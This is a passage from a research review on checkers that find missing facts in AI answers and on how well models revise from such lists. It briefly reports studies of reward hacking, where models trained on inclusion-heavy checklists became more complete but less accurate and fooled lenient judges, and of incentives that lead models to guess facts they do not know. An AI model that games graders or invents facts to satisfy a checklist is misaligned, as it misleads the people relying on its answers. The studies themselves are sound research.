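The method scored only 57.6 percent on FaithEval, while a single prompt to GPT-4o scored 78.1 percent. The verifier accepted reasonable inferences where the benchmark required an explicit statement. In one case, the passage said that a chief executive would step down "next year", but the benchmark required a precise date. A stricter verifier prompt raised accuracy to 90.2 percent. Jain and Garimella made that change after studying the errors, so a new dataset would be a fairer test. Anyone who sets up a checker also has to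 decide whether a draft that only implies a fact has covered it.

Access to the source passage seems to matter. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* describes a similar procedure without a source passage, in which a model wrote ten lists, combined them and then judged each entry itself. The filtered lists were no better overall than a single attempt, and even before filtering, the combined lists contained at most 55 percent of the right entries.

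Merging attempts into a single consensus claim can also drop a real gap that only one attempt noticed. *VeriFact* instead accepts any missing fact that at least one of three models flags. This found 85 percent of the missing facts that human annotators had identified, although those were facts that a claim extractor had overlooked rather than facts absent from an answer. Accepting every flag also lets in more false alarms, so it only makes sense with a filter afterward.

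### How well newer checkers find omissions

The most direct test of omission detection comes from Fox and colleagues in August 2026. They prepared 293 medical notes with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered, and paired each with its correct version. A judge from OpenAI's GPT family scored the notes under eight designs, which varied the instructions, the form of the answer and the number of votes. Depending on the design, the judge ranked the faulty note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when one had been removed, where guessing would give 50 percent.

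In real use, a checker has no correct version to compare a note with. On single notes, the design that was best at finding omissions in pairs flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the complete ones, so it barely detected omissions.

Breaking the task into parts worked better. The researchers' pipeline lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, removes unsupported or duplicate facts, grades the rest by severity, and checks whether the note contains each one. It flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The pipeline caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A single long prompt with the same steps, run with extra reasoning, caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. But the long prompt returns only a score, so only the pipeline produces a list of missing facts that a model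 could revise from.

The pipeline may have benefited from its resemblance to the procedure that created the test notes. A cruder method with separately written prompts ranked pairs of notes about as well, so the resemblance probably does not explain all of the gain. Giving the ordinary judge a list of facts produced about a third of the improvement, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact produced the rest.

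These detection rates are less of a problem for revision than they look. In 57 of the 293 notes, the removed fact was still fully stated elsewhere, so a reviser would have little to add. The detection rate with the long prompt was 7 percent in those cases, compared with 53 percent where the fact was completely gone.

The reliability of a flag also depends on how often notes are incomplete. If half of all notes had an omission, about 86 percent of the long prompt's flags would be correct. If only one in ten did, the figure would fall to about 40 percent, because there would be many more complete notes to flag by mistake.

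In November 2026, Lin and colleagues reported the precision of individual entries in lists made with OmitEHR. The method learns from past summaries which sentences of a hospital record clinicians tend to include. It selects the 100 most important sentences in a new record, and a language model checks whether the draft covers each one. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten entries for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4 percent of the entries as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4 percent. When GPT-5-mini estimated importance instead, the figures were 33.2 and 6.8 percent.

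Even the better list had about four entries in ten that neither clinician wanted. The clinicians also read a short machine-written background note on each entry, which may have influenced them. Recall is unknown because measuring it would have required the clinicians to read the entire records, about 580 sentences per stay.

Dejl and colleagues got much better results from a simpler checker in October 2025. They compared three methods:

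- The first splits the answer and the background texts into short statements and tests which ones imply others.
- The second writes questions about the texts, answers them from both the draft and the texts, and compares the answers.
- The third gives a model everything in one prompt and asks which facts the answer covers and which it omits.

In a manual check of 50 cases, the outputs were fully correct in 48, 66 and 88 percent, respectively. The single prompt's success seems to conflict with Fox and colleagues' results, but the prompt asked for lists of facts, while their ordinary judges gave one overall verdict. The test was probably also easier, since it used short texts that contradicted each other and answers known to reflect only some of them. On a second dataset with longer texts, the single prompt sometimes failed to match a fact in the answer with the same fact worded differently.

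### What to write in each entry

Suppose the Apollo draft leaves out what Michael Collins did. The checker can describe this gap in three ways:

- **The fact itself:** "Michael Collins stayed in lunar orbit."
- **A pointer to the gap:** "The answer does not say what Michael Collins did."
- **A general criterion:** "The answer should explain the role of each crew member."

Stating the missing fact leaves the model with the least to work out and gives the filter something definite to check. A pointer to the gap avoids supplying a wrong fact, but the model has to fill the gap from memory or a search. In the earlier test with deliberately damaged answers, Gemini 3 Flash did about as well with pointers as with full explanations. Invented details would be more likely with a weaker model or a more obscure fact.

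General criteria are the easiest to write before seeing a draft, and the same one can serve many questions, but they are the hardest to check. Fox and colleagues tested judges that used different kinds of criteria, again by asking which of two notes had the omission. A judge that scored broad qualities was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for one with a checklist of about 25 items per consultation and 82 percent for one that checked about 62 separate facts. The test measured how well judges detect omissions and did not cover how well a model revises.

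For most purposes, the best entry probably gives the fact, a supporting quotation and a grade for importance. Fox and colleagues' pipeline produces entries like this. If the checker can tell that something is missing but cannot confirm the fact, a pointer to the gap is safer.

### Filtering the list before use

Any rewrite can lose correct facts, so wrong entries should be removed from the list before the model revises the draft. An entry is wrong if the draft already contains the fact, the question does not call for it, or it is untrue. The following procedure combines steps from the systems above, whose results support the individual steps but not the whole sequence.

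1. **Separate and merge the entries.** Each entry should contain one fact. If one entry implies another, keep the more specific one, as Dejl and colleagues' first method does. "The crew brought back lunar rock" can go if the list also has "The crew brought back about 21.5 kilograms of lunar rock and soil."

2. **Look for each fact in the draft.** Have the checker quote the passage that states it, if there is one. An entry saying that Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon should go, because the Apollo draft says that he followed Armstrong onto the surface. If the draft covers only part of a fact, cut the entry down to the missing part. As in scoring, the checker should take one fact at a time.

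3. **Remove what the question does not need.** Armstrong's career as a test pilot is real but adds little to an account of the mission. How strict to be depends on the cost of a false alarm. When Fox and colleagues let their pipeline flag supporting facts as well as critical ones, detection rose from 24.6 to 59.0 percent, but it also flagged 35.7 percent of the complete notes. Importance grades need human checks too. A physician among the authors reviewed ten facts that the pipeline had called critical, and agreed about one at first and six after seeing more context.

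4. **Check that each remaining fact is true.** Suppose an entry says that the crew splashed down in the Atlantic. A reliable source gives the Pacific, so the checker can correct the entry. If no source supports a fact, remove it. A second source is useful because the first may be wrong or too certain. In one of the clinicians' notes that Fox and colleagues audited, a doctor's remark, "i think you've got a little contusion", had become a definite diagnosis.

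5. **Send only what remains.** Put the most important entries first. If the list is now empty, keep the draft as it is.

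## How much coverage a model gains from the list

When the list is correct, most large models add nearly everything on it. The clearest evidence comes from RefineBench, which gives the checker the required contents of each answer in advance. Models do far worse when they have to find the missing facts themselves, and results are mixed when the feedback explains a mistake without giving the correct answer.

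### The RefineBench test

Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 problems in 11 fields. The problems came from essay tests at South Korean universities, the California Bar Exam, mathematics and statistics problems from Stanford University, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Nearly half are in mathematics or statistics, 19 percent are in the humanities and social sciences, and 14 percent are in law. Each problem has an average of 9.9 checklist items, which serve as the expected facts, though many require a step of reasoning rather than a fact. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 items and judged 96.1 percent appropriate.

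The researchers tested 34 models, the newest from September 2025, with both guided refinement and self-refinement. Each model had five turns, one for the draft and up to four for revisions.

The main score is the pass rate, the share of problems for which the answer meets every checklist item. Lee and colleagues also report coverage. An answer that meets nine of ten items fails but gets 90 percent for coverage. The table shows both scores for seven models, as percentages, before any revision and at the fifth turn.

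| Model | Pass rate, draft | Pass rate, self-refinement | Pass rate, guided | Coverage, draft | Coverage, self-refinement | Coverage, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 | 72.5 | 71.4 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 | 67.9 | 64.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 81.1 |
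| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5 | 8.6 | 88.1 | 48.0 | 44.8 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.9 | 70.5 | 46.6 | 42.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 | 35.0 | 29.1 | 85.2 |

### What the list adds

Without help, the best pass rate was 31.3 percent, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When each model was given lists of the items it had failed, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7 to 98.4 percent. Coverage rose less, because the drafts already met many of the items. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 65 points in pass rate but only 26 in coverage. Coverage is the better measure for anyone who wants a fuller answer but doesn't need a perfect one.

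Most of the gain came from the first revision, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage from 72.5 to 94.7 percent. The next three revisions together added 3.7 points.

Lee and colleagues do not report incorporation or break rates, but limits on both can be calculated from the coverage figures. Claude Opus 4.1's drafts lacked 35.5 percent of the items, and its first revision raised coverage by 32.1 points, to 96.6 percent, so it must have added at least 90 percent of the listed items. The revision still missed 3.4 percent of all items. Even if the drafts had contained all of those, it lost at most 3.4 of the original 64.5 points, a break rate of about 5 percent. The same calculation gives a limit of about 7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are low compared with those of research agents revising long reports.

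Some weaker models lost coverage in the second revision while working from a correct list. Llama-3.1-405B's coverage rose from 37.1 to 82.8 percent with the first revision, then fell to 78.3 percent with the second. Coverage also fell in the second revision for Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but by less. Unless the judge was inconsistent, the second revision dropped more items than it added.

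Small models gained much less. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters finished with guided pass rates of 1.8, 20.9 and 30.1 percent. Size was not the only factor, since Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.1 percent and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B reached 64.9 percent. Ten of the 16 proprietary models scored above 90 percent, but only one of the eight open-weight models with 70 billion parameters or more did (DeepSeek-R1, with 91.4 percent). Lee and colleagues write that most models in both groups scored above 90 percent, which their figures support only for the proprietary models.

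GPT-5's guided score looks low for such a strong model, and the cause may be technical. The 21 percent of its final answers that failed covered only about a tenth of their items on average, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed answers covered about 70 percent. GPT-5's failed answers were probably empty or cut short. The experiment capped each output at 10,000 tokens (word fragments), and GPT-5 may have used them all on reasoning before it wrote anything for the judge.

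### Finding a gap and filling it

Self-refinement requires a model to identify what the answer should contain, detect what the draft lacks, and supply the missing content. A poor result does not show which of these steps failed.

Lee and colleagues separated the parts by showing two models the whole checklist after the first draft, without marking which items the draft had failed. The pass rates at the fifth turn were:

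| Help given | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| The whole checklist, with failures unmarked | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| The failed items only | 69.7% | 94.7% |

For both models, the unmarked checklist accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between no help and full help. Given a list of what the graders expected, the models could find and fill many of the gaps. Their main difficulty without it was identifying what belonged in the answer.

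The remaining difference probably overstates the value of marking the failures. After one revision, the unmarked checklist worked slightly better than the list of failed items for Llama-3.1-70B (45.0 against 43.2 percent) and not much worse for Gemini 2.5 Pro (70.7 against 76.4). The list of failed items pulled ahead in later rounds, but by then the two conditions also differed in how revision ended. A model with the unmarked checklist could decide that it had finished, while in guided refinement GPT-4.1 kept sending back whatever was still missing. Part of the advantage may therefore come from having an outside judge decide when to stop.

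In another test, the models received feedback on only half of the items. They addressed those items accurately but mostly missed the others. A partial list doesn't seem to make models review the rest of the draft.

How much work a model must do to add a missing item depends on how the item is worded. In one ecology problem, the model must pick the three correct groups of species and traits out of eight, and a checklist item includes the answer (1, 4 and 8). A model that receives this item as feedback can copy the answer. An item for a chemistry problem requires the response to use the measured molar mass to narrow down the formula, which the model still has to do itself. Lee and colleagues do not report results for the two kinds of item separately, so the near-perfect scores combine copying with problem-solving.

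RefineBench also lacks a test in which the model gets the checklist before writing the draft. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that a better first prompt could beat several rounds of revision, and the same could be true here. The results show that the information in the checklist is valuable, but not whether revision is the best way to deliver it.

### Revising without a list

Self-refinement lowered coverage for 21 of the 34 models. All 13 models without special training in reasoning lost coverage, and Llama 4 Maverick fell from 47.3 to 37.5 percent. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, did somewhat better. GPT-5 gained 5.2 points and Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 6.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave better answers at every turn with a larger reasoning budget, but its improvement from one turn to the next was not much larger.

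The effect of self-refinement also varied by field. In law, it raised Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0. In science and mathematics, the changes for the leading models ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.5.

Models also stopped too soon. On average, they declared their answers finished around the third or fourth turn, although no model ever passed more than a third of the problems. Proprietary reasoning models stopped earlier than open-weight ones. Models that continued for longer tended to have lower pass rates, but the extra rounds did not necessarily cause this, since weaker models may have gone on for longer.

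A model can lose much of its coverage when it revises without a list. DeepSeek-R1's first such revision changed little, but its second dropped 19.1 percent of all checklist items and added 8.1 percent. The previous answers had covered about 44 percent, so the second revision lost more than two-fifths of those items. The model lost no more than 2.6 points in any other revision. The pass rate only moved from 8.5 to 8.6 percent, so it did not reflect the loss.

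Lee and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's reasoning, which shrank by 69.7 percent after the first turn. When writing the draft, DeepSeek-R1 often stopped to reconsider and try another approach. In one example from a later turn, it mainly checked that its existing answer was consistent and concluded that the answer needed no substantive changes. The researchers identified these patterns by counting keywords, and they call for a more precise analysis. The shorter reasoning may explain why the model added so little, but it does not explain why so much correct content disappeared in one round.

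Self-refinement has a better record on questions with a single right answer. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared several correction methods on sets of about 100 questions and averaged the results over a range of models. Self-Refine raised accuracy from 75.1 to 81.8 percent on a set of mathematics problems and from 18.6 to 40.7 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But GPQA has four options per question, so the starting score was below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and some of that gain may only come from fixing badly formatted first answers. Another method, Reflexion, lowered accuracy on most of the tests when the models had no outside tools. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting score on most tasks.

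### The same judge on both sides

The most important limit on the guided results is that GPT-4.1 used the same checklist to list the missing facts and to score the revision. The experiment shows that models can use a correct list, but it does not test whether anyone could have drawn up that list without the reference answer. In the previous section, the checkers that worked without a reference answer missed many omissions and raised false alarms, so a system that relied on them would gain less coverage than these models did.

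Using the same judge for feedback and scoring can also inflate the score. GPT-4.1 agreed with human verdicts 90 percent of the time. The model gets another try at any item the judge wrongly fails, while an item the judge wrongly accepts is dropped from the list. The guided pass rates never fell from one turn to the next, which suggests that an answer was final once it had passed. If an answer lacks one item that the model cannot supply, and the judge wrongly accepts that item 5 percent of the time, independently at each reading, the chance that the answer passes at some point in four revisions is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Scoring with a second judge that took no part in the feedback would remove much of this effect.

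Like other coverage scores, these also take little account of invented details.

### Error-Informed Refinement

In a 2024 experiment, Error-Informed Refinement, Sachdeva and colleagues had Llama-2-13B rewrite answers using the sentences that their HaluQuestQA detector had marked as incomplete, along with the detector's reasons. The detector worked without a reference answer, and RefineBench has no such checker. The experiment also compared the detector's feedback with much simpler requests.

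They used three sets of questions: their own HaluQuestQA test set; ASQA, whose ambiguous questions need an answer for each meaning; and ELI5, from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. TIGERScore, a small model trained to find errors without a reference answer, checked the responses. The table gives the percentage of responses in which it found an error.

| Version of the answer | HaluQuestQA | ASQA | ELI5 |
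|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6 | 34.8 | 22.9 |
| New answer by Llama-2-13B, without the original | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.6 |
| Rewrite after a bare request to improve | 1.3 | 20.9 | 10.1 |
| Rewrite after a request to be more complete and accurate | 1.3 | 18.7 | 6.1 |
| Rewrite with the detector's feedback | 0.65 | 16.6 | 3.8 |
| Rewrite with the human experts' feedback | 2.6 | – | – |

The share of flagged answers fell from 19.6 percent to 0.65 percent with the detector's specific feedback, and to 1.3 percent with a bare request to improve. The HaluQuestQA test set had 51 answers, and the figures are averages over three runs, so the detector had one flagged answer out of 153 and the bare request had two. The detector's apparent advantage over the human experts, who had four flagged answers, is just as fragile.

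The other two sets give better evidence. On each, the detector beat the general request for completeness and accuracy by about two points, but the general request alone achieved almost 90 percent of the improvement. On ELI5, a new answer written without seeing the original did about as well as a rewrite after the bare request. Much of the gain there therefore came from replacing Reddit users' prose with the model's.

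TIGERScore detects errors but does not measure coverage, so the researchers also asked three people to compare original answers with rewrites based on the detector's feedback. The raters judged the rewrite more comprehensive in every HaluQuestQA pair, 62 percent of ELI5 pairs and 18 percent of ASQA pairs, and called the remaining ASQA pairs ties. They never judged an original more comprehensive, though they preferred the original overall in 40 percent of ASQA pairs.

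These ratings show that the rewrites were often fuller than the originals, but not that the detector's feedback was the reason, because the raters never saw the rewrites that followed a simple request. In RefineBench, by contrast, simple requests barely helped the models. The drafts may explain the difference, since many of the originals in the 2024 experiment were short answers by people, with obvious room for expansion, while the RefineBench models were revising their own long answers to hard problems.

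### When correct feedback is not enough

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, found that models are less able to correct their answers with good feedback than the guided results from RefineBench might suggest. In June 2025 they tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, science questions, trivia and multiplication.

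The procedure was generous to the models:

1. The model answers a question, and a program compares the answer with the correct one.
2. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini writes feedback. It can see the correct answer, all the earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full worked solution.
3. A filter masks the final answer if it appears in the feedback.
4. The model tries again with the whole history in view, for up to ten rounds.

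Correct answers were final, so accuracy could not fall. The researchers also estimated a target accuracy for each model, which it would have reached if it had successfully used all the feedback.

No model reached its target. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then leveled off. Llama 4 Maverick did best among the Llama models, with 73.3 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 96.5 percent on GPQA. Even the best models fell 15 to 25 points short of their targets on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. The AIME figures are rough because the competition has 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On multiplication with five-digit numbers, both versions of Claude became nearly perfect. When the task applied the rules of base 16 to ordinary-looking numbers, no model exceeded 20 percent after ten rounds.

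Llama 4 Maverick still scored much higher with GPT-4.1 mini's detailed explanations than when it was told only that its answer was wrong, by 26.7 points on AIME and 10.6 points on GPQA.

The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify why the two Claude versions left problems unsolved on four of the tasks. Depending on the task and version, it attributed 63 to 100 percent of the failures to the solver not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the others to bad feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96 percent of o4-mini's labels in a sample. On some multiple-choice questions, models kept choosing the same one or two options for many rounds, although trying a new option each time would eventually have given them the right answer.

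Jiang and colleagues then tested several possible causes:

- **Confidence:** A model might resist correction when it is sure of its first answer. The probabilities that it assigned to the words of that answer did not predict whether it would improve.
- **Familiarity:** A model might resist feedback about well-known subjects. The number of Wikipedia page views for the people and things in a question had no consistent relationship with accuracy.
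- **Complexity:** Problems that needed more steps of reasoning produced hardly any more resistance.
- **Hard questions:** If certain questions were to blame, different models should have got stuck on the same ones. There was little overlap.

None of these explained the problem, and two remedies were only partly successful. Making the model's output more random in each round produced more varied answers but hardly any more correct ones. Generating 25 answers and discarding those that repeated an earlier wrong answer worked better but still fell short of the targets. The second remedy is of little use for a missing-fact list, because a long answer with gaps is mostly correct and has no single wrong result to rule out.

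Both studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in RefineBench its guided pass rate rose from 8.4 to 93.3 percent, so differences between the tasks must explain much of the contrast. A RefineBench item often states what to add, and the model can usually keep the rest of its answer. In the other experiment, the model had to abandon its conclusion and work out a new one from feedback that did not reveal it. A missing-fact list is closer to the RefineBench case when it states each fact, and closer to the other experiment when it only points to gaps, particularly if the model has to calculate or infer what is missing.

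### Results from 2026

Lee and colleagues' 2026 version of RefineBench covers the same models as the original, so none is newer than September 2025. Newer studies of feedback mostly use problems with one right answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with damaged answers comes closest to testing a missing-fact list. In it, Gemini 3 Flash restored most deleted details even without feedback. This suggests that newer models can find more gaps unaided, at least when a single fault has been planted in a good answer.

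*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, February 2026) tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard mathematics, coding and puzzles. A second model could see the solution and gave hints without revealing it. All four models still failed many problems after several rounds. GPT-5 consistently did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had the higher guided score on RefineBench. This makes it more likely that the token limit, rather than an inability to use feedback, held GPT-5 back on RefineBench.

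Klissarov and colleagues also showed that training can improve a model's use of feedback. They rewarded Gemini 2.5 Flash for reaching the correct answer during such a dialogue. On a difficult mathematics test, its score after several rounds of hints came close to that of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on single attempts helped only slightly. The trained models changed their first answers more readily than the untrained ones, which tended to repeat them. Whether this training would help a model add facts to a long answer is untested. A model that changes its answers more readily could also drop correct content.

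A model that gets several attempts may also improve by luck. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, June 2026) measured this effect in 13 open-weight models, including the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Each model had up to ten attempts at a problem and stopped once it answered correctly. The table shows the average gain over the first attempt, in percentage points.

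| Task | Retrying without feedback | The model's own feedback | Feedback from the best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Programming contests | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced roughly half the gain of the best feedback. The benefit of feedback may be even smaller, because the researchers chose the most helpful source of feedback for each model after seeing the results. Retrying probably matters less for missing facts, since models that simply tried again on RefineBench gained almost nothing. A retry may solve a mathematics problem by finding its one answer, but when ten facts are expected, it must include all of them at once.

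Gains again came early. The first revision with feedback produced 31 to 58 percent of the total improvement, depending on the task, and the first five attempts produced 71 to 87 percent. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) similarly reports that when Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other small models refined their own code, they made most of their improvements to its efficiency in the first three or four of ten rounds.

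In most of these experiments, the models giving feedback did not have the correct answer. Supplying it to advisers from the Gemma 4 family raised final accuracy on the language puzzles from 19.5 to 46.3 percent, but helped much less on the other tasks. The answer helped most where the adviser would have struggled to work it out. A checker looking for obscure facts is usually in the same position, so a good reference should be most valuable for that kind of checking.

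Gains depended more on the revising model than on the adviser. Differences between revising models explained 77 to 97 percent of the variation in gains, while differences between advisers explained 1 to 12 percent. The revising models' share is so high partly because the 13 models ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B gave better first answers than Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained much more from feedback and finished ahead. Testing models on revision from missing-fact lists is therefore a better way to choose a reviser than comparing their first answers.

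## Keeping invented details out of the revision

When an entry in a missing-fact list names a gap but doesn't state the fact, a model that can't supply the fact correctly can still meet the request with a plausible guess. A judge that checks only whether the item is present will accept that guess.

The revision prompt may give the model no alternative to inventing a missing fact. In RefineBench, Lee and colleagues told the model to refine its answer by considering the feedback, but gave it no option for an item it could not supply. If the model writes that it lacks the fact, it fails the item and gets the same feedback in the next round. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that current training and evaluation favor guessing over acknowledging uncertainty.

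### One missing date, four replies

Suppose the tenth expected fact about Apollo 11 is only the date of the splashdown, 24 July 1969. The draft makes six claims, all true, that cover six of the ten facts. The list of missing facts has one entry, "Give the date of the splashdown", and the model does not know the date. In the table, a lenient judge accepts any statement of when the crew splashed down, while a strict judge requires the right date.

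| Reply | Coverage, lenient judge | Coverage, strict judge | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date: "The crew splashed down on 24 July 1969." | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 7 |
| Wrong date: "The crew splashed down on 26 July 1969." | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| Vague phrase: "The crew splashed down later that month." | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 7 |
| Admission: "I could not confirm the date of the splashdown." | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 6 |

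The model guessed the right date here by luck, but both scores count it as if the model knew it. An answer that admits not knowing the date scores no higher than one that ignores the entry.

Even a strict judge gives the model a reason to guess. If a guess has a probability p of being right, it adds p facts on average, and an admission adds none. That changes only if a wrong date costs something. With a penalty of c facts for each wrong one, guessing pays when:

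p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of one fact makes guessing worthwhile only above 50 percent confidence, and a penalty of three facts raises that to 75 percent.

A model's answer can also express too much uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that two countries held talks and that one wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. An answer that expresses uncertainty about every aspect of the negotiations omits both facts. The Apollo answer should express uncertainty only about the date.

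Lenient judges are common. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which a judge accepted a checklist item that three stronger models all rejected. In 21 percent of these cases, the answer matched only the item's broad topic, and in 18 percent the judge inferred content the answer never stated.

About 90 percent of the weight in their checklists rewarded including content, and under 9 percent went to checking correctness or avoiding something. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the medical checklists, using the more accurate of two judges. Three leading models then compared its answers with the original model's. When they could see the checklist, the three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose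 by 1.07 points and factual correctness fell by 0.85.

A missing-fact list has the same imbalance because it consists almost entirely of things to include. However, training affects a model much more strongly than a single request to revise, and Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence on the cause correlational. Adding an accuracy item to the list is one partial remedy. In an example from *Mubric* (2026), a seven-item checklist about tahini gave 100 points both to a good answer and to a copy with a false claim. After a refinement added an accuracy item and tightened others, the copy scored 87.5.

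### Precision in longer answers

Adding facts usually makes an answer longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changing only the requested number of words. A program split each answer into facts and checked them against Wikipedia, then Google. Precision, the share of facts that were supported, was 94.5 percent at 100 words, 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, precision fell only from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

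These averages understate the risk of error in the added material. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length and the first 100 words of a biography stay as accurate as before, the other 400 words have an error rate of about 10.5 percent, nearly twice the 5.5 percent of the short version.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Errors cause more errors.** They planted a wrong birth date in the first sentence and let the model continue. The later sentences were 91.2 percent accurate, compared with 90.8 percent after a correct start.
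- **Long text confuses the model.** They varied the length of an opening section and scored a fixed 200-word section on the person's career. Its precision barely moved.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** Answers with 200 words on each of two topics were 2.3 to 2.9 points more precise than answers with 400 words on one.

Only the third explanation held up. This is a problem for missing-fact lists, because a list prompts the model to add the facts it left out, which may include the ones it is least likely to get right.

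Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026) reported a larger decline in accuracy within answers by 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families. On one set of questions, 11.1 percent of Qwen3-32B's claims were false at the start of an answer and about 28 percent at the end, a rise of 153 percent. But on biographies, Qwen3-0.6B showed no clear change, since 97 percent of its claims were already false at the start, and the result for OLMo-3.1-32B was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

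Chakrabarti and Zhao and colleagues disagree about whether errors cause more errors. In Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, Chakrabarti found that a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, and this ratio grew with model size. However, neighboring claims often share a subject, so a model may get two in a row wrong because it knows little about that subject. The planted birth date is a more direct test of cause and effect, but it covers one older model and one kind of error. Chakrabarti also used a stronger model's word probabilities to steer the weaker model away from risky words, which cut false claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 percent.

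Training experiments show the same tension between coverage and truth. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B with different rewards:

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Groundedness only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
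| Both, plus a small reward for relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The first score penalizes long answers, because one unsupported sentence fails the whole answer. If each sentence had an equal and independent chance of being supported, that chance would be about 91 percent for the original model and 94 percent for the model trained on coverage. The trained model's sentences may therefore be no worse than the original's, but it writes more of them, so each answer would contain about 2.3 unsupported sentences instead of 1.5. This is a rough estimate from averages, but the researchers also found that support for individual claims changed much less than the other scores.

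Longer answers do not always contain more errors. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a prompt that set the length and structure of the answer cut the hallucination rate from 83.6 to 12.3 percent in one instruction-tuned model and from 72.8 to 14.8 percent in another. The rate barely changed in a base model that did not follow the instruction. The prompt probably changed which facts the models mentioned. A revision that changes an answer's format as well as its length may therefore gain or lose precision for reasons unrelated to the missing facts.

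### Putting the fact and its source in the list

The simplest safeguard is to have the checker supply each missing fact, so the model does not have to recall it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to build lists of criteria for medical questions. Their system searches trusted medical sites, splits what it finds into single facts, and turns those into criteria. It then looks for facts the criteria omit and removes any criterion the evidence does not support. An editor revises the answer using the resulting criteria and may not add other facts.

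The revisions scored 9.2 points higher for quality than the original answers. That score combines many qualities, so it does not measure how many invented details the sources prevented. Building the criteria took six model calls, about 11,000 tokens and 43 seconds per question. The criteria matched only half of the points in physicians' checklists for the same questions. A reviser limited to the listed facts would have missed the rest, so this safeguard reduces coverage whenever the search is incomplete.

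### Retrieving evidence for each gap

If the checker can identify a gap but not fill it, the system can search for the answer before the model rewrites. Chain-of-Verification (2023) corrects a draft by asking separate questions, but it relies on the model's own memory and is covered with the claim checks below. *Ask, Assess, and Refine* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) scored answers for citation errors and for content missing from the evidence, then turned the scores into written feedback. The paper reported better correctness and citation quality on three sets of questions.

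Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know What They Need*, made the missing information itself the basis for each search. Their method, MIGRES, works as follows:

1. Search with the original question.
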